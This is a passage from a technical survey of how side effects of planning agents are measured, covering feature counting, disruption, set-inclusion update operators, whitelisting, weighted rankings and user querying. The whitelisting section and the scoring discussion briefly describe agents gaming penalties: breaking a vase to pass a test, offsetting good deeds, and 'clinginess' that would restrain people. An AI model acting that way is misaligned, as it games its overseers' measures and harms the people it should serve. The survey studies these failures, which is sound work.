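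They tested this on twelve small problems. The number of side effects fell in ten of them, for example from 17 to 13 in a problem about a robot truck that leaks oil across a wildlife area, and from 5 to 1 in two problems from a floor-tiling domain. Planning took between 6 and 164 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary plans. The slowest problem was a storage task with irrelevant objects added. Without those objects, planning took 7 seconds and the number of side effects was the same.

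A smaller count didn't always leave other agents better off. In a third floor-tiling problem, side effects fell from 6 to 2, but the new plan made another agent's goal unreachable, which the ordinary plan had not done. Klassen and McIlraith therefore also define side effects by what other agents can still achieve.

The count also leaves out any change the agent reverses before it finishes. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of someone who leaves the house open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. Anyone could have walked in, but the final state doesn't reflect that risk. For such cases they suggest adding up the distances from the initial state after every step of the plan. If the parcel robot unlocks the door, spends three further steps inside and then locks it, the unlocked door adds 4 to the total instead of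 0.

### Plan disruption

The fewest side effects may take an absurdly long plan to achieve. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, therefore weigh the number of changes against the cost of the plan. They define the disruption of a plan π as

*D*(π) = |*I* Δ end(π)|,

where *I* is the initial state and end(π) the final one. Unlike the count of fluent side effects, disruption includes the changes the goal requires, but these add the same amount to every successful plan, as the delivered parcel did, so the two measures rank plans identically.

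Their main example is a truck that must take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. The truck starts at C. One plan brings the blue package to C, then carries the green one to A. The other carries the green package to A, then collects the blue one from B on the way back to C. Both plans have the minimum number of actions.

| | Start | Blue package first | Green package first |
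|---|---|---|---|
| Green package | C | A | A |
| Blue package | B | C | C |
| Truck | C | A | C |
| Disruption | | 6 | 4 |

Each object that ends up somewhere new adds 2 because the list encodes each position as a separate "at" feature, so one becomes false and another becomes true. The second plan scores lower because the truck returns to where it started, which is useful if C is its depot.

A designer could get the same result here by adding "truck at C" to the goal. Pozanco and colleagues object that in larger tasks nobody can tell in advance which features a plan can preserve, and that requiring too many would leave the task with no solution. Minimizing disruption avoids this problem because it never rules out a plan altogether.

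They also give limits on disruption that can be calculated without planning. Disruption is at least the number of goal features that are false at the start, since those have to change, and at most the total number of features minus the goal features that are already true, since those have to stay as they are. For the parcel robot the limits are 1 and 4, and both are attainable in principle. The limits can be much looser for other problems. For the truck the lower limit is 2, but no plan can score less than 4, because a package that arrives in one place has to have left another. If the feature list contained only the nine possible positions of three objects in three places, the upper limit would be 9, although moving all three objects would change only six of them.

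#### The exact and the approximate version

Pozanco and colleagues rewrite the planning problem in two ways. The exact version, which they call lazy, works much like Klassen and McIlraith's. Once the robot reaches its goal, the program checks every feature and adds a penalty ω for each one that differs from the initial state. This requires two extra actions for every feature and two more to mark the stages of the plan. The search also has no measure of how disruptive a plan is until the plan is complete.

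The approximate version, which they call eager, adds no actions. It adds a penalty of ω each time an existing action sets a feature to a value other than its initial one, and doesn't remove that penalty if a later action restores the feature. In their worked example, features A and B start true, and C and D start false. The first action makes A and B false and C true. The second makes B and D true, and also makes A false, which it already is. At the end, A, C and D have changed, so the disruption is 3. With ω at 1, the approximate version adds 3 for the first action and 2 for the second, a total of 5, because it counts A twice and still counts B, which is back to its initial value. The total can be too high in this way but never too low.

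Under the approximate version, a robot may avoid a route that disturbs things, but it never has a reason to put them back, because undoing a change doesn't remove the penalty for it. Suppose the parcel robot must unlock the door to get in, and locking it again adds 1 to the total the robot is minimizing. Under the exact version, the robot locks the door whenever ω is greater than 1. Under the approximate version, the penalty for unlocking remains either way, so the robot leaves the door unlocked however large ω is.

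#### How much disruption costs to avoid

In both versions, the program minimizes the plan's cost plus ω times its disruption, whether disruption is measured exactly or approximated. The weight ω is thus the extra plan cost that the designer will accept to avoid one change. Pozanco and colleagues tried three values. At 0.001, disruption mainly breaks ties between plans of equal cost. At 1, a change matters as much as a unit of cost. At 1,000, the program minimizes disruption first and uses cost to break ties.

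They ran a standard planning program on 1,847 tasks from 66 domains, with half an hour for each. The numbers of tasks it solved were:

| Problem given to the program | ω = 0.001 | ω = 1 | ω = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate version | 884 | 893 | 863 |
| Exact version | 138 | 123 | 123 |

It solved 948 of the original tasks, in which only plan cost mattered. On the 123 tasks it could solve in every form, the approximate version took about as long as the original, but the exact version could take ten to a hundred thousand times as long.

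Most plans were no less disruptive than the lowest-cost plan for the original task. With the approximate version, 109 of 869 plans were less disruptive at the lowest weight and 154 of 828 at the highest. Some were more disruptive because the program was minimizing the wrong quantity. With the exact version, the share of plans that improved rose from 10% at the lowest weight to 37% at the highest, and none got worse. The 37% is hard to generalize from because only the easier tasks were solvable in that version, and 65 of the 123 improved plans came from two domains.

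Klassen and McIlraith point out that designers write planning domains by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to describe side effects. A package-delivery domain, for example, has no symbol for a vase the agent might break. If the feature list covered the surroundings, the share of efficient plans with avoidable disruption might be much higher, which is another reason not to conclude that such plans usually avoid it.

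One satellite-scheduling task had room for a trade-off between plan cost and the number of changes. The plan for the original task cost 9 and made 8 changes, while the exact version with ω at 1,000 found a plan that cost 12 and made 3. The second plan has a lower total than the first when ω is above 0.6. Some of the other settings reduced disruption without raising the cost above 9.

### Equal and independent features

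The count gives all features equal weight and treats each change separately. Dalal chose single-feature changes as the unit to avoid favouring any feature, but also proposed to look into treating some differently, so that a reasoner would give up certain beliefs more easily than others. Pozanco and colleagues also treated all features equally, and would like users to be able to say which ones matter. *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008) describes the count as a very special distance, "counting properties assumed to be independent".

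For prediction, these assumptions have a precise justification. Suppose each feature changes with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and *p* is less than one half. Each additional change then multiplies the probability of a state by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is less than 1, so the states with the fewest changes are the most likely. The argument fails without independence. Dalal considers a machine whose behaviour could be caused by a fault in component *b*, or by faults in *c*, *d* and *e* together. Dalal's operator returns only the first diagnosis, while a rival theory by Reiter includes both. If *c*, *d* and *e* share a power supply, the second diagnosis could easily be correct.

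To justify using the count as a score, we have to relate it to harm. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes one feature from another should expect the same harm *h* from a change in any of them. If harms add up, she should expect *k* changes to do *kh* of harm, so the count ranks outcomes correctly on average. This is probably the best argument for the simplest form of Klassen and McIlraith's conservative policy. It requires *h* to be positive, which is plausible in a home where people have arranged things to suit themselves, but less plausible in one that badly needs tidying.

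Adding up harms is also an assumption. An unlocked door may do no harm while a lamp in the window suggests that someone is home, and a dark window may do no harm while the door is locked. Outcome B, with the door unlocked and the lamp off, could then be far worse than two separate counts of 1 imply. A scorer also usually knows something about which changes are worse. Almost anyone would know that a broken vase is worse than a lamp left off, and treating the two equally discards that information.

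### The cost of finding the nearest acceptable state

Counting the differences between two known states takes one pass through the feature list. If the user has listed several acceptable states, finding the nearest takes one pass for each. But people usually give a condition that an acceptable state must meet, and too many states can meet it to list. Suppose a house has twenty rooms with two lamps in each, and the user wants at least one lamp on in every room. Each room has three acceptable settings, so the house has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This case is still easy because each room can be checked separately. The distance from any outcome to the nearest acceptable state is the number of rooms with no lamp on.

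Finding the nearest acceptable state becomes hard when conditions share features. For example, a network of corridors might have a lamp at every junction, all switched off, and a user who wants each corridor lit from at least one end. The robot could easily satisfy the user by switching on every lamp, but to reach the nearest acceptable state it must find the smallest set of lamps that lights every corridor. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

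*Minimal Distance of Propositional Models* (Behrisch, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) classifies kinds of condition by how hard it is to find the nearest state that satisfies them. Some kinds allow a fast algorithm, and the rest are as hard as well-known optimization problems. If every condition fixes whether the number of true features in some group is odd or even, the search is the same problem as decoding a message sent through a noisy channel. A planning program has the added difficulty of finding an acceptable state that the agent's actions can reach.

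In Dalal's revision, both the old beliefs and the new information may be formulas. To find the distance between them, we ask whether some state that fits the beliefs and some state that fits the new information differ in at most *k* features. Dalal's procedure raises *k* one step at a time and checks consistency at each step. Halving the range of possible distances with each question is much quicker. With 1,000 features, ten questions are enough to find the smallest distance. Creignou, Pichler and Woltran (2017) explain in *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* that this pattern puts Dalal's operator in the class Θ₂P. This class contains the problems that a fast program could solve by putting a small number of questions to a solver for NP problems, where the number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

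Creignou and colleagues proved that Dalal's revision stays just as hard, by this classification, even when each condition involves at most two features and no condition can be met by making either of two features true. Revision that compares changes by inclusion is one level harder in general, but the same restrictions make it one level easier.

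## Comparing changes by set inclusion

Counting changes treats a broken vase and an unlocked door as equal because it adds up changes of different kinds. The inclusion measure never equates different changes this way, because it ranks two outcomes only when one has all the other's changes and at least one more.

Set inclusion ranks one outcome as closer to the intent than another exactly when every positive weighting of the features does. If one difference set is strictly contained in the other, its total weight is lower, since removing a change always lowers the total. If neither set contains the other, each has a feature the other lacks, and a large enough weight on that feature makes its outcome the worse one.

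Comparing changes by set inclusion assumes that an extra change never improves matters. A robot that leaves a floor wet and puts out a warning sign has changed more than one that only leaves the floor wet, but most people would prefer the sign.

### The possible models approach

The best-known use of inclusion is the possible models approach, Winslett's method for predicting the result of an action. It has five steps:

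1. Separate the laws that no action can break, such as "only one object fits on a duct", from the facts that an action may change.
2. List the states the world might be in before the action.
3. For each of them, find the candidate states, in which the laws hold and the action has had its stated result.
4. Work out how each candidate differs from the starting state, and discard it if another candidate's difference set is a proper subset of its own.
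5. Pool the surviving candidates from all the starting states.

In one of Winslett's living-room examples, a television blocks one ventilation duct and a birdcage blocks the other, so the room is stuffy. A newspaper and a magazine lie on the floor. When the robot moves the television to the floor, six of the possible resulting states are minimal under set inclusion. In one of them, nothing else moves, so the first duct is clear and the room is no longer stuffy. In two others, the newspaper or the magazine moves onto the free duct and the room stays stuffy. In the other three, the birdcage moves to the free duct, and its old duct is left empty or is blocked by the newspaper or the magazine.

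The state in which the newspaper flies remains minimal because the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy. Both of these change in the sensible result, where only the television moves, so neither state's difference set contains the other's. Counting changed features would rule out the three states in which the birdcage moves, since each has six changes and the others have four, but it would keep the flying newspaper. To get only the sensible result, Winslett has to rank the features, minimizing changes of location before changes in blockage and stuffiness.

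### Borgida, Satoh and Weber

Three other methods from the 1980s also compare difference sets by inclusion, but over different states. Borgida's method (1985) adds the new information if it fits at least one state the reasoner thinks possible, and otherwise works like the possible models approach. Satoh's method (1988), as Delgrande and colleagues define it, pairs every old state with every new one and keeps a new state only if one of its pairs has a difference set that is minimal among all pairs. Weber's method (1986) finds the same minimal difference sets but merges them into one list of features. Features on the list may change freely, and the rest must match some old state.

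The neighbour from the earlier examples illustrates how the methods differ. She believes that the vase is whole and that the house is either ready for a guest (door unlocked, lamp on) or shut up for the night (door locked, lamp off). The middle columns of the table show what she concludes about the door from two reports. For the last column, she instead starts by knowing that the door is locked, the lamp is on and the vase is whole.

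| Method | Where it looks for minimal changes | "The lamp is on" | "The lamp is on and the vase is broken" | "The vase is broken or the lamp is off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winslett | From each old state separately | Door unknown | Door unknown | Exactly one is true |
| Borgida | The same, but only if the news contradicts her beliefs | Door unlocked | Door unknown | Exactly one is true |
| Satoh | Over all pairs of old and new states | Door unlocked | Door unlocked | Exactly one is true |
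| Weber | Over all pairs, then merges the results | Door unlocked | Door unlocked | One or both are true |

The report about the lamp distinguishes update from revision, because only the possible models approach allows that the house was shut up for the night until someone switched the lamp on. When the vase is broken too, the guest state needs only the change {vase}, while the night state needs {lamp, vase}. Satoh's and Weber's methods discard the larger set because it contains the smaller one. The other two methods never compare changes that start from different states.

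If a scorer has a single reference state, the methods of Winslett, Borgida and Satoh select the same outcomes. The choice among them matters only when the user would accept several states or when nobody knows which one she intended.

### Outcomes that inclusion cannot rank

The share of outcome pairs that inclusion can rank falls quickly as the number of features grows. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ possible difference sets, and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs in which one is a proper subset of the other. Inclusion ranks 65 of the 120 pairs (54%) in the four-feature house, but only 11% of pairs with ten features and 0.6% with twenty. Two different outcomes with the same number of changes are never comparable.

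Treating incomparable outcomes as tied can also lead to a contradiction. The broken vase (C) is not comparable with the unlocked door (A) or with the unlocked door and dark lamp (B). If C were tied with both, A and B would be tied with each other, but A is closer than B.

Logicians handle this with partial orderings, which may leave some pairs unranked. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* presents two theorems by Katsuno and Mendelzon, one for update operators based on partial orderings and one for those based on complete rankings. Inclusion violates a postulate in the second theorem. Suppose the house was in order and a report says that the door is now unlocked or the vase is broken. Inclusion selects A and C. A second report adds that the lamp is off or the vase is broken. C fits both reports, so a reasoner with a complete ranking would drop A and keep C. Inclusion also drops A, but it adds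 B, because no remaining outcome beats B once A is ruled out.

### Getting a score

The simplest way to score an outcome by inclusion is to check whether it is dominated, meaning that the agent could have completed the task with a difference set that is a proper subset of the actual one. Suppose the parcel robot can reach only outcomes A, B, C and D, and that in D the door is unlocked, the lamp is off and the vase is broken.

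| Outcome | Difference set | Dominated by | Result | Share of the other outcomes that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {door} | none | pass | 0 |
| B | {door, lamp} | A | fail | 1/3 |
| C | {vase} | none | pass | 0 |
| D | {door, lamp, vase} | A, B, C | fail | 1 |

The pass is fair to a robot that could only get in through the door. But a robot that breaks the vase to avoid unlocking the door also gets it, which becomes a serious weakness once an agent can choose its outcome based on how it will be scored.

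If the robot could also have reached the intended state, that state would dominate every other one, because the empty set is a proper subset of every non-empty set. Only the intended state would then pass, making the test identical to the all-or-nothing measure. The test therefore adds something to that measure only when the robot cannot reach the intended state.

Scoring an outcome by the share of other outcomes that dominate it gives more than two grades, but it also brings back the trade-offs that inclusion was meant to avoid. If all sixteen states of the house were feasible, 2ᵏ − 1 of the other fifteen would dominate an outcome with *k* changes. One change would score 1/15, two 3/15, three 7/15 and four 1. This is the same order as counting, with larger gaps, and two trivial changes would again score worse than one broken vase.

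Another possible score is the number of steps in the longest chain of difference sets that starts with the outcome's own, each a proper subset of the one before. In the table, A and C score 0, B scores 1 and D scores 2. When every state is feasible, this score equals the count of differences.

A planning program can run the pass test on an outcome with *k* changes by making at most *k* checks, without listing everything the robot could have done. Each check determines whether some plan reaches the goal while leaving one of the changed features, and all the unchanged ones, as the user intended. For B, the program would check whether the robot could have delivered the parcel with the vase whole and the door locked, and whether it could have done so with the vase whole and the lamp on. The second was possible, so B fails. Computing the share requires counting all the feasible outcomes that dominate,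 and that number could be enormous.

### Requests with "or"

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Ann or Ben, neither of whom knows yet, that the parcel has arrived. Telling one person changes one feature, and telling both changes two. An agent that tells both has strayed under the inclusion measure, because {Ann, Ben} contains both {Ann} and {Ben}. Counting the changes, or adding them up with any positive weights, gives the same result.

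Delgrande and colleagues describe a robot ordered to put a book, a magazine or both on the floor. The possible models approach predicts that it will put down exactly one. *On updates with integrity constraints* (Herzig 2005) gives a version in which Sherlock Holmes starts from a state where neither the butler nor the gardener is the murderer. He can then suppose that either of them did it, but not that they did it together.

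Sometimes the user wants the narrow reading of "or". If the message is a secret, each additional person who hears it makes things worse. If it is a reminder about a meeting, telling both people is harmless and may even be better. A scorer can't tell which reading is intended from the word "or" alone, so it needs some information about the purpose of the request.

Minimal change also goes wrong when the new information is an "or" sentence that was already true. Suppose a coin lies heads up, and someone tosses it without looking at the result. She knows only that the coin now shows heads or tails, which was true before the toss. The smallest change is no change, so by this method she predicts heads. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj, in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, object that this makes an unpredictable action predictable.

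The problem is harder to notice when the starting state is uncertain. Suppose the user knows that Ann and Ben have either both heard the news or both not heard it, and asks the agent to make sure that at least one of them knows. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) works through a case with the same structure, applying inclusion to each starting state separately. If neither had heard, exactly one now knows, and if both had, both still do. Together, these outcomes allow one or both to know, so the result looks like an ordinary "or". But a scorer with a record showing that neither had heard would still mark down an agent that told them both.

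#### Freeing the features in the request

According to Herzig, the proposed solutions all relax the requirement of minimal change. The simplest is to let every feature mentioned in the request change freely and require all others to stay the same. Delgrande and colleagues attribute a rule of this kind to Winslett's later work and call it arguably the weakest reasonable approach to update. Under this rule, it is acceptable to tell Ann, Ben or both, but not Carol.

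The outcomes the rule allows depend on how the user phrases the request. "Tell Ann" is logically equivalent to "tell Ann and Ben, or tell Ann and not Ben", but the longer version mentions Ben, so it allows the agent to tell him. Doherty and colleagues call this the redundant atom anomaly. They fix it by freeing only the features that make a difference. A feature is redundant if replacing it throughout the sentence with "true" gives a sentence equivalent to the one you get with "false". Telling Ben is redundant in the longer version, so it isn't freed, and both versions then allow the same outcomes.

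The reasoner can apply the corrected rule without listing states. She forgets the freed features by keeping only what her old beliefs imply about the other features, then adds the new information. Dalal's procedure also works by forgetting features, but one at a time and only until the new information is consistent with the beliefs that remain.

Forgetting everything about the freed features can be too permissive. Suppose the lamp is on, the heater is off, and the user asks for at least one of them to be on. The rule would allow the robot to switch the lamp off and the heater on. *Propositional update operators based on formula/literal dependence* (Herzig, Lang and Marquis, 2013) uses a finer rule that forgets only the facts on which the new information has a negative influence. Here the reasoner forgets that the heater is off but keeps the fact that the lamp is on, so the robot may switch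 the heater on as well but may not switch the lamp off. For Ann and Ben, the finer rule still allows the agent to tell both.

Delgrande and colleagues instead let the wording of a request affect the outcome. Their operator breaks the request into parts, works out what each part gives and combines the results. "Ann or Ben" gives the same narrow result as the possible models approach, but "Ann, or Ben, or both" also allows telling both. The two requests are logically equivalent, so most logicians would count the difference as a defect. A user might find it convenient, because she can say which "or" she means.

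#### Changes that follow from other changes

Comparing by inclusion can also fail to single out the expected outcome when laws connect features. Herzig discusses a circuit with two switches in which the light is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. At first both are up and the light is on. Someone then flips the first switch. The light should go out, which gives the difference set {first switch, light}. But the law also holds if the second switch moves too and the light stays on, which gives {first switch, second switch}. Neither set contains the other, so inclusion keeps both. Counting changes doesn't help, since each set has two members.

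Doherty and colleagues add causal rules. A rule becomes active when its condition changes from false to true, and the features in its consequence may then change without penalty. Once the switches are in different positions, the light may go out. No rule makes a switch depend on the light, so the second switch has to stay where it was. A score that used these rules would distinguish an agent that flipped one switch and put the light out from an agent that flipped both.

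### Ten update operations compared

Herzig and Rifi tested their ten update operations against the inclusive reading of "or" and laws such as the one for the switches, as well as against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. For the many violations of the postulates, they mostly blamed the postulates and not the operations. Delgrande and colleagues report their verdicts on all eight:

| Postulate | What it requires | Verdict |
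|---|---|---|
| U1 | The new information is true afterwards | desirable |
| U2 | If the new information was already certain, nothing changes | undesirable |
| U3 | Consistent beliefs and possible news give a consistent result | desirable |
| U4 | Equivalent wordings give the same result | desirable |
| U5 | Updating by one sentence and then adding another is at least as informative as updating by both together | undesirable |
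| U6 | If updating by either of two sentences makes the other true, both updates give the same result | undesirable |
| U7 | From a fully known state, whatever could result from each of two updates could also result from updating by "one or the other" | unimportant |
| U8 | The reasoner updates each possible starting state separately | desirable |

The coin is a counterexample to U2, and Doherty and colleagues give one for U5. A book is on a table and a magazine is not. A robot takes the book away, puts the magazine on the table, or does both. Someone then notices that at least one of the two is on the table. She can conclude that the magazine is there, but not whether the book is. Combining what she knows about the robot's action with what she noticed is equivalent to knowing that the magazine is on the table. If the robot's whole task had been to put the magazine there, the book would still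 be on the table. U5 therefore requires her to conclude that the book is there, which she has no reason to believe.

Herzig and Rifi conclude that only two of the ten operations are satisfactory. The possible models approach and Forbus's count both give "or" too narrow a meaning to meet their standard. Doherty and colleagues prove that their corrected rule satisfies U1, U3, U4 and U8 and violates the other four, as Herzig and Rifi recommend. The rule also treats "or" as inclusive and, with causal rules added, handles the switches.

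Agreement among methods is weaker support for a postulate than an argument about cases. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) relies on the postulates that Herzig and Rifi call "uncontroversial", and explains that these are the postulates satisfied by every operation Herzig and Rifi studied. A different selection of operations could have produced a different list.

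The objections to U2 are weaker for scoring than for prediction. If the user asks for the lamp or the heater to be on and the lamp is already on, doing nothing is sensible and follows from U2. The tossed coin is different because the toss was an event whose result nobody chose. The objection to a narrow reading of "or" applies to both scoring and prediction.

### Whitelisting

Allowing the features in a request to change freely gives the scorer a list of permitted changes, and an outcome passes if its difference set is a subset of that list. Whitelisting, a 2018 proposal for limiting the side effects of AI agents, uses a similar test, but its list comes from examples of acceptable changes that the designer shows the agent, not from the request. The agent incurs a penalty for any other kind of change.

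Unlike the pass test for dominated outcomes, this test needs no information about what else the agent could have done. It can also distinguish the vase from the door without numerical weights. If the list permits unlocking the door and switching off the lamp, A and B pass and C fails. However, whoever wrote the list still had to judge that the vase matters more.

The changes on the list have a direction, so a designer can permit mending a vase but not breaking one, which isn't possible when changes are only counted. In the original proposal, the changes are from one kind of object to another rather than between true and false. The agent keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is, for example 90% vase and 10% debris. If its action shifts probability from one kind to another and that change isn't on the list, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift. The penalty is therefore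 graded, even though each change is either on the list or not.

The first test used 100 randomly generated grids, each no larger than five squares by five. The agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and the reward included no penalty for breaking objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist finished every grid without breaking any. At the highest noise level, it failed to finish about ten grids. The grids contained no other people or agents, and whitelisting's worst problems arise when others are present.

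An agent that incurs a penalty for every unlisted change has a reason to prevent other people from making such changes. Its designers call this clinginess. At the extreme, the agent might best avoid penalties by putting everything, including the people, into some kind of protected stasis. Comparing with the do-nothing state, an obvious repair, would still penalize the agent for people's reactions to what it does, as when the resident turns off the lamp and goes to bed once the parcel arrives.

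Supporters of whitelisting hoped that it would also prevent offsetting, in which an agent does some good and then undoes it to keep its total impact low. An agent might save a vase from falling, collect its reward and then break the vase, since it would have broken anyway. A whitelist would penalize the agent for breaking the vase but not for saving it. Critics replied that this works only if the list also covers the later consequences of the task. If an agent cures people of a disease, for instance, they live longer, and longer lives may not be on the list. Supporters answer that the designer can list the cure itself, and that the remaining problem is clinginess again, because the agent is penalized for whatever the cured people go on to break.

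Some harmful changes don't count as a change in the kind of object. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive may destroy its data, but the object is still a hard drive. A slow enough change may look like sensor noise, which the penalty discounts. The list also depends on how the agent divides up the world. If the agent starts to see a floor as a collection of tiles, removing the tiles may no longer count as breaking up the floor.

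An incomplete list of harmless changes usually makes the agent miss opportunities rather than cause damage, provided that the listed changes are harmless in every situation. It can also make a task impossible, since every available plan may involve some unlisted change. A related method therefore lets the agent ask a person about a small number of features outside the list. Benchmarks that fail a software agent for any unexplained change to stored data apply the strict version of the test, usually without letting the agent ask.

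## Giving features weights or ranks

A whitelist sorts changes into permitted and forbidden, so it can't express that one forbidden change is worse than another. The weighted measure can. If each feature *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ of zero or more, the distance is

*d*(*r*, *o*) = Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the features *i* in *r* Δ *o*.

If every weight is 1, this is the counting measure. The weights in the parcel example (10 for the vase, 3 for the door and 1 for the lamp) imply that a broken vase is worse than three unlocked doors but better than four.

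For prediction, the weights can come from probabilities. If features change independently, each with probability *p*ᵢ below one half, the most likely states are those with the lowest total weight of changed features when *w*ᵢ = ln((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ). A lamp that fails on one day in ten gets a weight of 2.2, and a vase that breaks on one day in a hundred gets 4.6. These weights measure how unlikely a change is rather than how harmful it is, so a priceless vase on a wobbly shelf would get a low weight, although a weight based on harm would be high.

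### Rankings

In a ranking, a change in a more important feature outweighs any number of changes in less important ones. To compare two outcomes, the scorer counts the changes at the most important level and looks at the next level down only if the outcomes tie.

The weights in the parcel example already behave like a ranking, because 10 is more than 3 + 1 and 3 is more than 1. In a bigger house they would not. Leaving four doors unlocked at 3 each scores 12, which is worse than breaking the vase, whereas a ranking with the vase at the top makes the broken vase worse however many doors there are. A ranking is attractive for harms nobody would trade, because under finite weights an agent may accept such a harm to avoid enough lesser ones. It is less attractive if the top feature is false whenever the vase has a hairline crack, since the crack would then count as worse than any number of unlocked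 doors.

A designer can turn any ranking into weights by making each weight larger than the sum of all the weights below it. Doubling each weight (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) is enough. With twenty features, the top weight is 524,288, so an average over many tasks would reflect little besides the few most important features.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a ranking in 1979 for a different purpose, comparing possible worlds. On his theory, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is true if some world with both the button press and the holocaust is closer to ours than any world with the button press alone. Critics objected that a world where the button fails is more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis answered with a list of priorities, which *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (Kroedel and Huber, 2013) quotes in full. The first is to avoid large, widespread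 violations of the laws of nature, the second is to maximize the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity matters little or not at all. Making the button fail would take an extra small violation, such as a miracle in the wiring, and the resulting world would still match ours only approximately, so the world with the holocaust counts as closer.

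### Parametrised difference revision

An ordering of features can also be used only to break ties. *Revision Operators with Compact Representations* (Peppas, Williams and Antoniou, 2024) develops parametrised difference revision, a generalization of Dalal's operator in which the reasoner first counts the changed features. If two difference sets are the same size, the closer one has more features at the least important level. If they are equal there, the reasoner compares the next level up. When all features are on one level, the result is Dalal's operator.

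Peppas and colleagues illustrate the method with a circuit that contains two adders and a multiplier. An engineer believes that all three work, then learns that at least one doesn't. Multipliers are less reliable than adders, so she puts the multiplier lowest in the ordering and concludes that it alone has failed. With Dalal's operator, she could conclude only that exactly one component has failed. In a second version, she learns that the fault is in the multiplier or the first adder. She again blames the multiplier, and her view of the second adder doesn't change, whether she thought it was working, thought it was broken or had no opinion.

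In another scenario, an observer takes a strange animal for a bird, sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. She should still believe that it is red, and under this method she does, because giving up that belief would be an extra change. The ordering doesn't affect this result, so Dalal's operator gives the same answer. Peppas and colleagues include the case because a well-known set of postulates for repeated revision handles it poorly.

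The main advantage of parametrised difference revision is that the user has to specify only one ordering of the features. In general, a revision method needs a ranking of all the states for every consistent set of beliefs. For the four-feature house, that would be 65,535 rankings of 16 states. By the usual classification, parametrised difference revision is also no harder to compute than Dalal's operator.

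The method has a serious limitation for scoring because it always ranks one change as closer than two. If the lamp matters least, the door more and the vase most, outcome A (door unlocked) ranks closest, followed by C (vase broken) and then B (door unlocked and lamp off). Peppas and colleagues name this limitation as the major difference from weighted distances, which can rank one grave change as farther away than several trivial ones. It can also make the method favor a less likely diagnosis. If multipliers fail one time in ten and adders one time in a thousand, two failed multipliers are more likely than one failed adder, but the method would select the failed adder.

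Its tie-breaking rule is also awkward for a scorer. Suppose the house has a front door and a back door, both ranked between the lamp and the vase. One robot breaks the vase and switches off the lamp, while another leaves both doors unlocked. Both make two changes, but the first robot's outcome counts as closer because one of its changes is at the lowest level. To make the ordering protect the vase, a scorer would have to start comparing from the top level.

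### The designer's judgement

The simplest way to get weights is to have the designer set them before the agent acts. She can check them by working out the trade-offs they imply. If she thinks four unlocked doors are better than a broken vase but the weights favor breaking the vase, then the vase's weight of 10 is too low. She has to revise the weights whenever she refines the list of features, for example to divide the vase's weight among its body, neck and handle.

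Her judgement can't cover harms she hasn't thought of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that seized the hair of a woman asleep on the floor after mistaking it for dust. This problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. Adjusting the weights would not have helped if the feature list had no entry for people's hair.

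Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that the task and its side effects may be measured in different units, such as minutes of travel and splashed pedestrians. Their earlier work avoids converting between the two by ranking the task above the side effects, while allowing the agent to give up a fixed amount of task performance to cause fewer side effects. Someone still has to choose that amount. Because the task comes first, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable where side effects threaten safety.

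### Asking the user

A user knows things about her house that a designer doesn't, so the agent could ask her what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into those the agent may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about, which it leaves alone until the user says it may change them. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and in some cases moving a box.

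Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first discards those that no optimal plan would change, whatever the user's answers. If it can then ask about *k* of the remaining features, it calculates, for each possible set of *k* questions, the most it could lose by not having asked a better set. It chooses the set with the smallest such loss. In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, this method matched exhaustive search in every comparison between the two, and it scaled much better as *k* grew. Its advantage over a simpler greedy rule was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four of them.

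The user's answers sort features into free and locked, which amounts to weights of zero and infinity. If every route changes a locked feature, the robot can't use these weights to work out which change would be least bad. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that starts without a plan it knows to be safe. It asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. The order of the questions affects how many it has to ask. In one example, two routes share a change that the user will allow with probability 50%, and each also needs a change of its own that she will allow with probability 60%. Asking about the shared change first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when the robot starts with the change most likely to be allowed.

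To get weights, the agent would have to ask the user for comparisons, though it may not need many. Whether C is worse than B depends only on whether a broken vase is worse than an unlocked door and a dark lamp together. If the door has a weight of 3 and the lamp 1, any weight above 4 for the vase makes C worse than B, so the user doesn't have to choose between 5 and 50.

An agent can also learn penalties from people's reactions to its actions. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased or late, and the person and the agent may describe the world in different terms. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) pairs learning from feedback with having the user alter the surroundings. For example, a user who rolls up the rug before a robot pushes a box across the room doesn't need to decide how bad a dirty rug would be.

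### Inferring weights from the state of the world

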